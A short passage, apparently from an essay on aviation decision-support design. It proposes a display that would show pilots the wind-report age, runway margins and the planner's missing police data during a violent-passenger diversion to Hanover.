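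A display for the violent-passenger diversion could follow the same approach. It would show the age of the wind report, the runway margin without the headwind, and the same figures for the larger airport. It would also state that the planner had no data on police. The pilots who diverted to Hanover had received only a general warning that the planner ignored anything missing from its table. With this display, pilots would see which fact was missing while they were still deciding, but only if the designers had thought of police beforehand.
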